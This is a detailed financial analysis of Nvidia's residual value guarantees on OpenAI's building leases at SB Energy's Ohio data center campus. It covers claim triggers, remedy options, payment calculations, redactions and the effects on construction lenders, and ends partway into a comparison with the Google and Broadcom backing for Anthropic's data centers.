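Nvidia signed a set of guarantees with SB Energy companies, each tied to the lease of a particular building, rather than one guarantee for the whole campus. It announced them on August 17 in a Form 8-K, which listed US companies file after important events. Nine days later, Nvidia attached a template for the contracts, titled "Form of Residual Value Guaranty", to its quarterly report. The template leaves the landlord's name and the dates blank, and Nvidia redacted many of the numbers. SB Energy also calls the promise a residual value guarantee in its IPO filing, according to SiliconANGLE.

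If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying for a building, Nvidia chooses what happens to the lease and may then owe the landlord money. The 8-K describes the payment as "generally equal to any shortfall" between the guaranteed minimum value and what a replacement lease or a sale brings in, as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026).

### When the guarantee takes effect

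Each guarantee takes effect when OpenAI's lease of the building it covers begins, so signing the contracts didn't expose Nvidia to any immediate claim. In its quarterly report, Nvidia divides the covered part of the campus into nine phases, one for each data center, and expects the first in its fiscal year 2029. That year begins around the end of January 2028, which fits OpenAI's plan to open the first 800 megawatts in 2028. According to its August blog post, Nvidia expects the remaining phases by 2030.

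Nvidia's exposure will therefore grow gradually. If the $105 billion were spread evenly over the nine buildings, each would account for about $11.7 billion. If OpenAI failed after only three had opened, Nvidia would have about $35 billion at stake under the guarantees then in effect.

Nvidia also owes nothing for lost value until the building is ready for service, meaning that the landlord has finished it to the standard required for handover to the tenant. Kress named readiness as one of the conditions for the guarantees to take effect, in a statement quoted by Jon Peddie Research. The landlord must meet this standard even if OpenAI's lease has already ended, as though Nvidia were the tenant. Nvidia can dispute whether the building is ready, but it redacted the procedure for settling disputes. If the landlord decides that finishing the building no longer makes commercial sense, the two companies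 can agree to abandon it, which ends the guarantee.

The template also defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" (RFS means "ready for service"). Judging by the name, someone may owe this payment if a lease ends before the building is finished. Nvidia redacted the amount and any clause that would show who pays, so it could be a payment from OpenAI to its landlord. The visible terms still put most of the risk of an unfinished building on SB Energy and its construction lenders.

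### What counts as a default

A claim can begin if OpenAI becomes insolvent in a way that breaches the lease, or if it fails to pay certain costs within the grace period. Nvidia redacted the definition of these costs, but they are amounts due under the lease. They probably include power charges as well as rent, because the contract groups the lease with SB Energy's agreements for electricity and transmission.

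After a missed payment, the landlord can collect the guaranteed value from Nvidia only if it has the right to terminate the lease and intends to do so. The wording appears to apply this requirement to insolvency too, although the 8-K's shorter description leaves it out. A landlord that would rather wait for OpenAI to recover therefore can't collect from Nvidia in the meantime.

The landlord can make a claim without terminating the lease or even sending a termination notice. This is probably because of bankruptcy law. US courts generally stop a landlord from ending a lease merely because the tenant has filed for bankruptcy, so if the guarantee required termination first, a claim could be delayed in court for months.

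Before any of this happens, Nvidia can fix the default itself. The landlord must notify Nvidia of a default before terminating the lease or the power agreements, and Nvidia can then pay or perform in OpenAI's place, though it has no obligation to. A month's rent on a 472-megawatt building is roughly $95 million at SB Energy's average. If OpenAI missed one payment because it was briefly short of cash, Nvidia could pay that sum and keep OpenAI in the building.

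If nobody cures the default and the landlord wants to end the lease, it sends Nvidia a second notice. Nvidia then has a set period to check that the conditions for a claim are met, and must keep certain payments going during that time. Nvidia redacted the length of the period and the payments. The landlord can't terminate the lease until Nvidia has had the chance to choose a remedy.

### Nvidia's five choices

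Nvidia can choose any of the following before the checking period ends:

- **Take over the lease.** Nvidia becomes the tenant, or names another company to do so.
- **Relet the building.** The landlord must make commercially reasonable efforts to find a new tenant.
- **Sell it.** The landlord must put the property on the market.
- **Let the lease end.** The template calls this the "Rejection Option", a term borrowed from bankruptcy law, in which a failed company can reject a lease it no longer wants.
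- **Wait.** Nvidia can put off the decision for up to a year while it covers certain costs, and can pick one of the other four at any time during that year.

Some press accounts describe a fixed sequence instead. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, SB Energy must first try to relet the site at the same price, then try to sell it, and can turn to Nvidia only if both fail. The same article lists Nvidia's five choices, which don't fit that sequence. In the template, reletting and selling are alternatives. Nvidia could ask for a sale on the first day without anyone looking for a tenant, or take over the lease without doing either.

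The published text also doesn't require the new rent to match the old one. But Nvidia redacted the detailed terms of every choice except waiting, and under those terms a failed attempt to relet may well lead to a sale. One unredacted phrase suggests that the landlord can choose reletting in some circumstances. A redacted clause limits or changes what happens after certain choices. The published terms show that Nvidia doesn't always have to try reletting before selling, but they don't show how freely it can choose.

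Taking over the lease is the only choice that would clearly make Nvidia a long-term tenant. Nvidia would take on the rest of the lease instead of paying for lost value, which could cost more than the guaranteed amount. It would presumably do this only if it wanted the computing capacity or had another company ready to use it. Letting the lease end looks like the most expensive choice if there is no new rent or sale price to subtract from the guaranteed value, unless the redacted terms allow an appraisal to be used instead.

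### How the payment works

A schedule attached to each contract sets the guaranteed minimum value, and the value in force when Nvidia pays is the one that applies. Nvidia expects its obligation to fall over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent. A default in the fifteenth year would therefore normally cost Nvidia less than the same default in the second, if the building fetched the same price.

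As an example with invented numbers, suppose a building's guaranteed minimum value is $10 billion when OpenAI defaults, and Nvidia chooses a sale. If the building sells for $6.5 billion after costs, Nvidia pays the missing $3.5 billion. If it sells for $11 billion, Nvidia pays nothing for lost value, and the landlord doesn't owe Nvidia the extra $1 billion because the formula can't go below zero.

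Reletting is harder to value because the money arrives over many years. Suppose instead that a new tenant agrees to pay $0.8 billion a year for the 14 years left on the lease. The new rent adds up to $11.2 billion, more than the guaranteed $10 billion. But a dollar of rent in 2040 is worth less than a dollar today, so the parties would probably discount the later payments. At a discount rate of 8%, the new rent is worth about $6.6 billion today and Nvidia would owe about $3.4 billion. At 5%, it is worth about $7.9 billion and Nvidia would owe about $2.1 billion. The template defines a discount rate, but Nvidia redacted the number and the formula that would show how the parties use it.

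If Nvidia had instead guaranteed the rent on the same building, at $1.2 billion a year for the remaining 14 years, it could have owed up to $16.8 billion, minus any rent from a new tenant. That total overstates the difference between the two guarantees, because Nvidia would have had 14 years to pay it. Discounted at 8% a year, the payments are worth about $9.9 billion today, so if the building turned out to be worthless, the rent guarantee would cost Nvidia about as much as guaranteeing the building's value at $10 billion.

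The residual value guarantee differs from a rent guarantee when the building still has value. A landlord with a rent guarantee from a company as strong as Nvidia has little reason to sell for $6.5 billion, since it can keep collecting $1.2 billion a year. Under the residual value guarantee, the $6.5 billion from a sale reduces what Nvidia owes, and Nvidia can request the sale. Once Nvidia has paid the shortfall and any outstanding costs, the landlord must release it from all further obligations on that building.

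### The cap, and the money that comes first

Nvidia's total liability under the guarantees for the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts is capped at $105 billion. Each contract also has its own limit, which changes over time and comes from the same schedule as the guaranteed minimum value.

Written when only the 8-K was available, State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) left unresolved whether the cap applied before or after subtracting proceeds from a new lease or sale. The template mostly resolves this. It limits Nvidia's liability for the loss calculated by the formula, and the 8-K describes that loss as what remains after recoveries. In the invented example, the buyer's $6.5 billion is subtracted first, and only Nvidia's $3.5 billion counts toward the cap.

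The limit on each contract has exceptions, though. Some costs that Nvidia pays don't count toward it, and the template refers to another exception inside the redacted loss formula, so Nvidia could owe more on one building than that building's limit. These extra payments probably still count toward the overall $105 billion, since the 8-K describes it as a cumulative cap on Nvidia's payments without mentioning any exception, but the published text doesn't quite prove this.

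Before asking Nvidia to cover the unpaid running costs, the landlord must use OpenAI's security deposit and any money available from a debt service reserve account, which holds cash for loan payments. For an initial period, whose length Nvidia redacted, the landlord must pay anything left over from its own funds. After that it can ask Nvidia to pay, but it must make reasonable efforts to keep the costs down.

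The landlord must also pursue OpenAI's parent company under the parent's own guarantee, and claim on the tenant's insurance for lost rent and interrupted business. As long as Nvidia keeps up certain payments, the landlord has to pursue the parent and the insurers at the same time as it pursues Nvidia. It doesn't have to finish either effort before turning to Nvidia, which matters because a bankruptcy case against OpenAI's parent could last for years.

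Anything the landlord, SB Energy, collects from the parent or the insurers lowers Nvidia's limit by the same amount. If the money arrives after Nvidia has paid for the lost value, SB Energy must pass it on to Nvidia.

### Buildings, rent or both

The Next Web reported that under the signed contract, unlike the July proposal, Nvidia guarantees the value of the buildings rather than what OpenAI owes. State of AI's headline says Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion of rent. Neither account exactly matches Nvidia's blog post, which limits the company's support to certain parts of the rent and power bills and to a "specified residual-value commitment."

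The contract contains two kinds of payment, which explains most of the disagreement. The main one covers lost value, and Nvidia owes it only if the landlord recovers less than the guaranteed minimum. Nvidia may also have to pay certain bills, probably including rent and power, as they come due. This can happen while it checks a claim, while it delays its choice, or after a default once the deposit and reserves have run out. The Next Web describes the main payment correctly but leaves out the smaller ones.

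According to the template, the guaranteed minimum value consists of costs related to the data center, power and transmission, so it isn't purely a forecast of what a buyer would pay for the building. Nvidia also expects its exposure to fall as OpenAI pays its rent. Paying rent doesn't lower a building's market price, so the schedule probably tracks the costs that rent hasn't yet covered. This is an inference, since Nvidia didn't publish the schedule.

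In short, Nvidia guarantees a minimum recovery on each building and may pay some bills along the way, but it has not promised to pay OpenAI's rent for 20 years. Based on SB Energy's averages, rent on the nine buildings comes to about $207 billion over that period, almost twice the $105 billion cap.

### What Nvidia gets in return

OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for "any and all amounts actually paid," according to the 8-K. OpenAI would owe this money after going bankrupt or failing to pay its rent, so Nvidia may recover little of it. Under the template, Nvidia's claims against OpenAI also rank behind the landlord's, which makes recovery harder. If Nvidia collects anything on those claims before it has paid the landlord in full, it must give the money to the landlord.

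Only Nvidia and the landlord sign the template, which doesn't include OpenAI's repayment promise. That promise is probably in the separate, unpublished letter agreement, although Nvidia redacted the name of the other party to that agreement.

The template contains the 20-year exclusivity, which covers Nvidia's designs for AI computing hardware. The quarterly report describes the exclusivity as "subject to limited exceptions", but neither document discloses the exceptions.

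It is also unclear whether the exclusivity continues if the guarantee ends early. OpenAI could reach the required credit rating in the fifth year of a lease, which would release Nvidia from the guarantee with 15 years of exclusivity left. The exclusivity clause sets a minimum of 20 years and doesn't tie it to the length of the guarantee. Nvidia would probably argue that the exclusivity continues, but the text straight after the clause is redacted, and SB Energy might have negotiated an exit there.

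The landlord can't change the lease, the power purchase agreement or the transmission agreement without Nvidia's written consent, and Nvidia isn't liable for the results of any change made without it. Without this rule, SB Energy and OpenAI could agree to larger obligations after signing and leave Nvidia to guarantee them.

### What ends the guarantee

The template lists nine ways for the guarantee to expire, three of them redacted; The Next Web lists three. A guarantee ends on the twentieth anniversary of its lease or when Nvidia, OpenAI or OpenAI's parent has paid the full amount owed for lost value. It also ends if OpenAI or its parent reaches a set credit rating or provides an acceptable guarantee from a bank or an equivalent promise from an insurer.

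OpenAI can also end the guarantee by terminating the lease as its terms allow. The lease isn't public, so nobody outside the deal knows when OpenAI may do this or what it would have to pay. If OpenAI could leave cheaply, SB Energy could be in trouble, because it would lose its tenant and Nvidia's guarantee at the same time. SB Energy's lenders will presumably insist on a large termination fee or strict limits on termination.

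Nvidia can also be released from its guarantee if a replacement tenant, or a company guaranteeing that tenant's lease, has a high enough credit rating. This condition would serve little purpose if reletting always released Nvidia immediately, so Nvidia might have to guarantee the new tenant's lease for a while, particularly if the tenant is another AI company without a strong rating.

Nothing in the published text restores the guarantee if OpenAI reaches the required rating and later loses it. If OpenAI qualified in 2031 and rating agencies downgraded it in 2034, SB Energy would have to rely on OpenAI and its parent for the rest of each lease, just when it most wanted Nvidia's support. Lenders can reduce this risk by requiring a high rating or requiring OpenAI to hold the rating for some time, and the redacted terms may include such requirements.

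### What Nvidia redacted

Universal Asset Owners expected the quarterly report to reveal the guaranteed minimum values and the credit rating that would end the guarantee. It revealed neither. NVIDIA redacted or omitted:

- the formula for the loss that Nvidia must cover
- the schedule of guaranteed minimum values and liability limits for each building
- the discount rate
- the credit ratings that would release Nvidia, including those for a replacement tenant and for a bank or insurer
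- the definition of the lease and power costs that Nvidia may have to pay
- most of the terms for taking over a lease, reletting, selling or letting the lease end
- the length of the period for checking a claim, three of the events that end the guarantee and the exceptions to exclusivity

SEC rules let a company redact contract terms that are not material and that it treats as private. Nvidia said everything it redacted met that description, including the formula that would determine how much of the $105 billion it owes. The formula seems material, although no one outside the deal can judge without seeing it.

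State of AI considered the value schedule more important than the cap, which is right for estimating Nvidia's likely losses. The cap is only the most that Nvidia could owe. A default in the eleventh year might cost Nvidia nothing if the guaranteed value of a building falls quickly in the first ten years, but it could cost several billion dollars if that value stays near its starting level until late in the lease. The public documents are consistent with either pattern.

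The template gives a clue to the missing formula by defining how to calculate the annual return on the landlord's own investment. No visible clause uses that return, so the landlord's profit must matter somewhere in the redacted terms. Nvidia might be guaranteeing the landlord a minimum return, or its payment might shrink once the landlord's profit passes some limit. These two arrangements would affect SB Energy's shareholders very differently.

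### Coverage per gigawatt

The guarantee shrank by $145 billion, the figure in Hong's headline, mostly because it covers fewer buildings. The July proposal of $250 billion covered the whole 8 IT-gigawatt campus, at about $31 billion per IT-gigawatt. The signed guarantee covers the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts, at about $25 billion each.

| | July proposal | Signed guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | about $250 billion | up to $105 billion |
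| Computing load covered | 8 IT-gigawatts | 4.25 IT-gigawatts |
| Amount per IT-gigawatt | about $31 billion | about $25 billion |
| What Nvidia supports | the lease and the developer's financing, according to press reports | a minimum recovery on each building, plus some lease and power costs |

If Nvidia had kept the July amount per gigawatt and covered only the nine buildings, it would have guaranteed about $133 billion. Leaving out the other eight buildings therefore accounts for about $117 billion of the reduction, and covering less per gigawatt accounts for the remaining $28 billion. The signed terms are somewhat better for Nvidia than those in the mid-August report, which described a guarantee of under $120 billion for about half the site, or almost the same amount per gigawatt as in July.

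This comparison assumes that the $250 billion covered 8 gigawatts of computing. If the July negotiators were counting 10 gigawatts, the original proposal was also $25 billion per gigawatt, and the coverage per gigawatt didn't change. Either way, a dollar of guaranteed rent isn't the same as a dollar of guaranteed minimum value, because under a minimum-value guarantee Nvidia gets credit for what the landlord can recover from the building.

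The $25 billion is also more than the buildings seem likely to cost. SB Energy plans to spend an average of a little under $20 billion per IT-gigawatt, or about $9 billion for a 472-megawatt building, while the cap averages $11.7 billion per building. The guaranteed minimum value includes power and transmission costs, which probably explain part of the difference. The planned $4.2 billion of transmission work can explain only a small share of the roughly $21 billion gap across the nine buildings. Long-term commitments to buy electricity, interest during construction and a return for the landlord might explain more, but Nvidia hasn't published a breakdown.

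### The option on the rest of the campus

Nvidia can extend its support to the other eight buildings but is not obliged to. The remaining capacity is about 3.8 gigawatts according to Nvidia's filings and 3.75 according to its joint announcement with SB Energy, both consistent with the 3,776 megawatts in SB Energy's filing. Nvidia can add support in phases, so it could see how OpenAI's finances and the first buildings turn out before backing more.

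The $105 billion cap covers only Nvidia's initial commitment. The template provides for adjusting the combined guaranteed value if Nvidia signs more guarantees for the campus. At the same amount per gigawatt, supporting the other eight buildings would add about $93 billion, for a total of about $198 billion. That total would cover the whole campus and be about $50 billion less than the July proposal. The actual figure could differ because no published term requires later guarantees to use the same rate.

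Nvidia doesn't appear to have used the option by October 25, 2026. Its guarantees connected with OpenAI were still capped at $105 billion then, according to EconoTimes. The cap on all its guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion because of other commitments. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees, and could not yet have owed any for Ohio, where the first lease isn't due to start until 2028.

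## What the guarantee does and does not do for construction lenders

SB Energy will need construction loans long before the first building opens, which is due in 2028, but Nvidia pays for lost value only once a building is ready for service. If a bank lends in 2027 and SB Energy never finishes the building, Nvidia doesn't cover the bank's loss. The guarantee still helps the bank, which expects another lender to pay off its loan once the building opens. That lender will be more willing to do so if Nvidia has promised to pay for lost value.

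eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026) expected the larger July proposal to help SB Energy raise construction financing. The signed guarantee can help too, but mostly through this later refinancing. The examples below use the same 472-megawatt building as before. It costs $9 billion, of which the owners put in $2 billion and a bank lends $7 billion.

### Before a building is finished

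A half-built data center earns no rent and has few possible buyers. SB Energy warned in its IPO filing that it might not complete its projects "on the anticipated timeline or at all," Latitude Media reported. The warning deserves some weight because SB Energy has never operated a data center, although companies routinely include such warnings. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

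A power shortage is probably the most likely reason a building would stay unfinished or unusable. The existing grid can supply fewer than two of the nine buildings Nvidia has backed, and the rest depend on new gas plants and transmission lines. In its November filing, SB Energy said it had no agreement with any government body, binding or not, on funding or building the gas plants. Portsmouth Gas DevCo had applied to build a 1.77-gigawatt plant at the site, but by mid-November it had not formally applied for a second plant of 5 gigawatts, and nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to pull back from reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy maintains it has access to the turbines it needs.

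If SB Energy and Nvidia agree to drop a building, the guarantee on that building ends and Nvidia pays nothing for lost value. The guarantees on other buildings continue. The published terms don't require the lender's consent, so a bank would probably write a veto into its own loan agreement. It's unclear what happens if Nvidia refuses to drop the building, but a refusal wouldn't help the lender much, because Nvidia would still owe nothing for lost value until SB Energy finishes the building.

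Suppose SB Energy abandons the example building after spending $5 billion, with $2 billion from the owners and $3 billion from the bank. If the land and equipment sell for $1.5 billion, the bank takes all of it and still loses $1.5 billion, and the owners lose their whole $2 billion. Pike County (2026) has also proposed a tax agreement under which SB Energy would owe $120 million in early payments by September 2029, even if no building was operating.

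If OpenAI's lease ends before a building is finished, the guarantee could give a bank a reason to keep lending. Nvidia can still owe money in that case, as long as SB Energy finishes the building to the agreed standard.

Suppose OpenAI fails when the building has cost $5 billion and needs $4 billion more. Without a guarantee, the finished building might sell for only $5 billion. The bank would then lose $2 billion if it lent the remaining $4 billion, but only $1.5 billion if it stopped and sold the site. If Nvidia has guaranteed that the finished building will be worth $7 billion, the bank can lend the remaining $4 billion and recover its full $7 billion loan.

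However, this works only if the guarantee has already taken effect, and NVIDIA expects that to happen as the data center goes into service. If OpenAI failed a year before then, the bank might have no guarantee.

### Delays and overruns

Nvidia's guarantee does not cover the costs of construction delays or overruns, even if the building eventually opens. If SB Energy has drawn the full $7 billion at 9% interest, a year's delay adds $630 million of interest. SB Energy also goes without about $1.1 billion of rent. A 20% cost overrun would add $1.8 billion, almost as much as the owners' whole investment in the building.

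A lender could also lose the guarantee if construction is long delayed. SB Energy's leases give OpenAI termination rights and other remedies tied to milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If OpenAI terminated the lease, Nvidia's guarantee would end too, leaving the lender with a late building and no tenant or guarantor. Lenders will want to know how long a delay would allow OpenAI to terminate, which isn't public.

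In many projects, an outside contractor takes on part of this risk by agreeing to build for a fixed price and pay damages for each week of delay. SB Energy does much of its design and construction work itself, according to Quartr. A fixed price that one SB Energy company promises another leaves the risk within the group, though SB Energy can still pass some of it to subcontractors and equipment suppliers.

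The owners carry most of the remaining risk. SB Energy had raised more than $1.8 billion from SoftBank, OpenAI and the investment firm Ares over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). At the end of September, it had $997 million of unrestricted cash and $1.2 billion of debt due within a year. Those are small sums for a company planning to spend $173 billion on data centers, and a 20% cost overrun on a single building would exceed its unrestricted cash.

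Nvidia takes some completion risk as a shareholder. SB Energy can spend Nvidia's $3 billion investment on construction, and Nvidia could lose that money if the campus fails. Nvidia has already paid half, under a contract that will give it shares at 90% of the IPO price. The other half depends on the IPO, and Nvidia's agreement to pay it expires if the share purchase hasn't closed by May 15, 2027. That deadline matters because SB Energy has considered waiting until next year to go public, according to The Information.

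Nvidia's guarantee doesn't protect lenders during construction. SoftBank could cover much of that risk with a completion guarantee, a promise to pay whatever it takes to finish a project. SB Energy already relies on one from a parent company for a smaller project due within a year, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Ohio lenders will probably ask for something similar, but it would be a much larger commitment than the guarantee for the smaller project.

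The bank can also refuse to pay the next installment of the loan if the remaining budget won't finish the building. The owners then have to add money or stop work. This limits the bank's losses, but doesn't help it recover money already lent for a building that never opens.

### After OpenAI moves in

Once a building is ready and its guarantee is in force, Nvidia covers the risk that OpenAI leaves and the building is worth less than the guaranteed minimum value. Whether that is enough to repay the lender depends on how the minimum compares with the loan balance at the time.

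Suppose the guaranteed value starts at $7 billion, the same as the loan, and falls evenly to zero over 20 years. After ten years it would be $3.5 billion. But on a 20-year loan at 6.5% with equal yearly payments, SB Energy would still owe about $4.6 billion, because the early payments are mostly interest. If OpenAI then defaulted and the building sold for $4 billion, Nvidia would owe nothing for lost value because the sale price exceeded the guaranteed value, and the lender would be about $600 million short.

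If the guaranteed value instead started at $11.7 billion, the average share of Nvidia's $105 billion cap, it would still be about $5.9 billion after ten years, well above the loan. Nvidia redacted the actual schedule, but a lender will presumably insist on seeing it.

Nvidia also owes its payment to the landlord, not to the bank. The template lets the landlord transfer the guarantee to a new owner along with the lease, or sell the building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. A lender will want a claim on both the building and the payments so that SB Energy can't separate them.

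A bank with a mortgage on the building has to agree not to interfere with Nvidia's rights. In return, Nvidia has to sign a reasonable agreement with the bank if the landlord asks. If the bank foreclosed, Nvidia would keep its choice between reletting, selling and the other remedies, and the requirement to use only Nvidia's equipment would probably continue. That could deter some buyers of the building.

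The money could also arrive more than a year late if Nvidia checks the claim and then delays its choice. If the costs Nvidia must pay in the meantime include the full rent, the lender can probably keep collecting interest. If they don't, SB Energy may run short of cash, particularly since it has to use up its loan reserves first.

Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults. If OpenAI pays its rent on time but SB Energy can't repay its bank, perhaps because the building went far over budget, Nvidia owes nothing.

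### Refinancing the construction loan

Nvidia's guarantee is most useful when SB Energy replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt, because the new lender doesn't take on construction risk. It can inspect a working building, see whether OpenAI is paying, and rely on the guarantee, which is already in effect.

The template also lets SB Energy, when it is arranging a financing, ask Nvidia to certify that the guarantee is still in force. Nvidia has ten business days to respond. Without this certification, a new lender would have to worry that the two companies had changed the terms or that an event that ends the guarantee had already occurred.

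But Nvidia hasn't promised to refinance anything. If bond markets shut down in 2029 while OpenAI was still paying rent, the construction lender would have to extend its loan or take over the building. Extending would probably make more sense, since the building would be earning rent, but the lender's money would be tied up for longer than planned.

The banks also need their money back so that they can finance later buildings. SB Energy says that since it began, it has raised more than $17 billion from over 25 banks and other lenders, including JPMorgan, Bank of America and the three largest Japanese banks. At $7 billion each, the nine backed buildings need about $63 billion of construction loans, nearly four times as much. The banks wouldn't have to provide all of it at once if long-term lenders paid off the first loans while later buildings were still going up. A guarantee that makes the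 first refinancing easier could therefore help pay for construction elsewhere on the campus, even though Nvidia doesn't guarantee that construction.

### Cheaper loans and bigger loans

The guarantee can reduce the interest rate and increase the amount a lender will lend. The rates below are illustrative, not quotes for the Ohio campus.

If Nvidia's support lowers the spread by 2.5 percentage points on $100 billion of debt, SB Energy saves $2.5 billion in interest in the first year, about an eighth of the rent OpenAI would pay each year on the finished campus. The yearly saving shrinks as SB Energy repays the debt.

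The guarantee's effect on the size of the loan could matter more. Lenders want a project to earn more than it owes them each year, so that they still get paid if something goes wrong. They measure this with the coverage ratio, the cash available for loan payments divided by the payments due. If a project has $10 billion a year available for loan payments and the lender wants a ratio of 1.5, yearly payments can be at most about $6.7 billion. A less worried lender might accept a ratio of 1.2, which allows payments of about $8.3 billion.

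The annuity formula converts those payments into a loan. For equal payments at the end of each year for 20 years, at interest rate r:

loan = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + r)^−20) / r

The formula adds up what all 20 payments are worth today, with later payments counting for less. Each dollar of yearly payment supports $9.13 of debt at 9% interest and $11.02 at 6.5%.

| Support for the debt | Interest rate | Coverage ratio | Largest yearly payment | Largest loan |
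| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI alone | 9% | 1.5 | $6.7 billion | $61 billion |
| Lender gives the guarantee partial credit | 7.5% | 1.35 | $7.4 billion | $76 billion |
| Lender gives the guarantee full credit | 6.5% | 1.2 | $8.3 billion | $92 billion |

The project earns the same $10 billion in every row, but the loan grows by about $31 billion, or 50%, from the top row to the bottom. Lowering only the coverage ratio would raise the loan to $76 billion, slightly more than the $73 billion from lowering only the interest rate.

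The example is close to the project's real scale, since rent on the nine backed buildings is a little over $10 billion a year at SB Energy's average. If all of that rent were available for loan payments, a $61 billion refinancing would fall about $2 billion short of repaying the $63 billion of construction loans, but either of the larger loans would cover them. Lenders would probably lend well under $92 billion, though, because the nine buildings cost only about $84 billion and they would want the owners to keep some of their own money at risk.

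These results depend heavily on running costs, which SB Energy must pay before its lenders. If those costs took 15% of the $10 billion, the three loans would shrink to about $52 billion, $64 billion and $78 billion. The middle loan would then be just enough to repay the construction loans. So the guarantee has to improve the terms noticeably, though it doesn't have to make lenders treat the campus like Nvidia's own debt.

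These terms are also for buildings that have opened. A construction lender may charge more because it still faces the risk of delays and cost overruns, even if it is confident about the refinancing.

### Why Nvidia's rating may not carry over

The simplest way for SB Energy to borrow cheaply would be to issue bonds with the same credit rating as Nvidia. Agencies such as S&P and Moody's generally allow this only if the guarantor promises, unconditionally and irrevocably, to pay the bonds in full and on time. Nvidia's guarantee doesn't appear to meet that standard. It covers a building's value instead of the bond payments, starts only after certain conditions are met, and can end early if OpenAI's credit improves enough.

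Agencies also look at whether a guarantor has given up the legal defenses it could use to delay or avoid paying. Nvidia waives some rights in the template, but it redacted which ones. An agency that has read the full contract could therefore reach a more favorable view than the public version supports.

The guarantee could still raise a rating by increasing what lenders recover after a default and making refinancing more likely. A rating agency would have to compare the value schedule with the debt outstanding each year, and check that someone would pay the interest while Nvidia verified a claim or the landlord looked for a buyer. Investors have accepted a residual value guarantee as part of the support for bonds financing Meta's Hyperion data center, but Meta is both the guarantor and the tenant there.

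S&P normally assesses a project's construction separately from its later operation, and the weaker assessment limits the rating until construction is over. Nvidia's guarantee could greatly improve the assessment of a building's operation, but a bond sold during construction could still get a low rating. SB Energy therefore has a reason to borrow from banks first and sell bonds after buildings open, unless SoftBank or someone else guarantees completion.

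### What SB Energy has borrowed so far

No construction loan or bond for the Ohio campus had become public by early December 2026. When the companies signed the lease in August, OpenAI said development still depended on financing, permits, environmental reviews and infrastructure. It is therefore too early to measure how much Nvidia's guarantee has changed SB Energy's interest rate.

SB Energy had $4.6 billion of gross debt across the company at the end of September. It plans a new credit facility and expects to use the first borrowing from it to repay about $473 million of existing loans, so that borrowing wouldn't pay for new buildings in Ohio.

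The closest precedent is a $999 million bond that an SB Energy subsidiary sold to institutional investors in May. It was SB Energy's first high-yield bond, meaning one rated below investment grade, and its largest project financing up to then, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it. The money was for a 70-megawatt development, probably the Cosmos data center, which has 50 megawatts of computing load, because SB Energy's other data center sites are far larger. If so, SB Energy borrowed about $20 million per megawatt of computing load, roughly the average full cost per megawatt of its data centers.

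That shows investors will lend to SB Energy at high-yield rates for a small project. One Ohio building needs seven times as much money, and the nine backed buildings together need 63 times as much. Financing all nine with high-yield debt would commit much of that market's money to one developer and one tenant, so SB Energy will probably also need banks and investment-grade bond buyers.

### The eight buildings without a guarantor

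Nvidia hasn't yet backed the last eight buildings, which total about 3.75 IT-gigawatts and would cost around $74 billion at SB Energy's average cost. OpenAI has agreed to lease them. If Nvidia declines to extend its guarantee, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). SB Energy can also terminate leases if the required credit support isn't in place by the deadlines, as Cape Fear Advisors found in the November filing.

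Lenders therefore probably won't have to decide whether to finance these buildings on OpenAI's credit alone. The more likely problem is that OpenAI can't find a guarantor in time and SB Energy never starts building. If the new guarantee covered the same amount per gigawatt as the signed one, the guarantor would have to promise about $93 billion, which few companies could do. OpenAI might not need a new guarantor if it got a strong enough credit rating, since that would release Nvidia from its existing guarantees, but the published terms don't show whether the same exception applies to the later leases.

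By around 2030, lenders to the last eight buildings should know how much the earlier buildings cost, how late they opened and whether OpenAI pays its rent. If the first nine buildings go well, completion risk will look smaller and a new guarantor may be easier to find.

The last eight buildings also matter to lenders on the first nine. The landlord companies are separate, so one building's lenders can limit their exposure to losses on another, but all the buildings share power infrastructure. SB Energy has committed $4.2 billion to transmission work, or about $250 million per building if it builds all 17. If it stops after nine and can't scale the work back, the cost per building rises to about $470 million.

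## Google's and Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic's data centers

Anthropic had much the same problem as OpenAI. It had no credit rating, and banks would not lend it enough to buy the chips it needed, according to The Decoder. It rents its chips and buildings instead. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, guarantees most of the debt that pays for the chips Anthropic rents, and Google guarantees rent on the buildings.

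Google guarantees the rent that Fluidstack owes at five data centers, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains. Fluidstack is a cloud company that leases the buildings from their developers and supplies the space to Anthropic. The data centers have about $15.2 billion of debt, separate from the $35 billion of debt for the chips, which Broadcom guarantees. One summary from June 2026 confused the two guarantees and credited Google with backing $35 billion of Anthropic's obligations at the five data centers.

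### Who owns the chips and who pays for them

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's alternative to Nvidia's processors. They belong to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. Atlas SP Partners, a financing arm of the investment firm Apollo, put $800 million of equity into the vehicle and in effect owns it, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Investors led by Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend the vehicle $34.5 billion.

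The vehicle buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The lenders release their money in about 16 installments as the racks arrive, so they never have much money at risk without hardware behind it. Construction lenders in Ohio can't protect themselves this way. Epoch AI expects the vehicle's lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

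The purchase covers more than 1 gigawatt of computing, or roughly a million TPUs. According to Financial Times sources cited by The Decoder, Google was already spending record sums and didn't want the chips on its balance sheet, and Broadcom didn't want to tie up its capital in them. Google guarantees nothing in this part of the arrangement.

### Why the debt has three tranches

The vehicle's debt comes in three tranches, or layers. Holders of the two senior tranches have first claim on the rent and the racks, and holders of the junior tranche get what is left.

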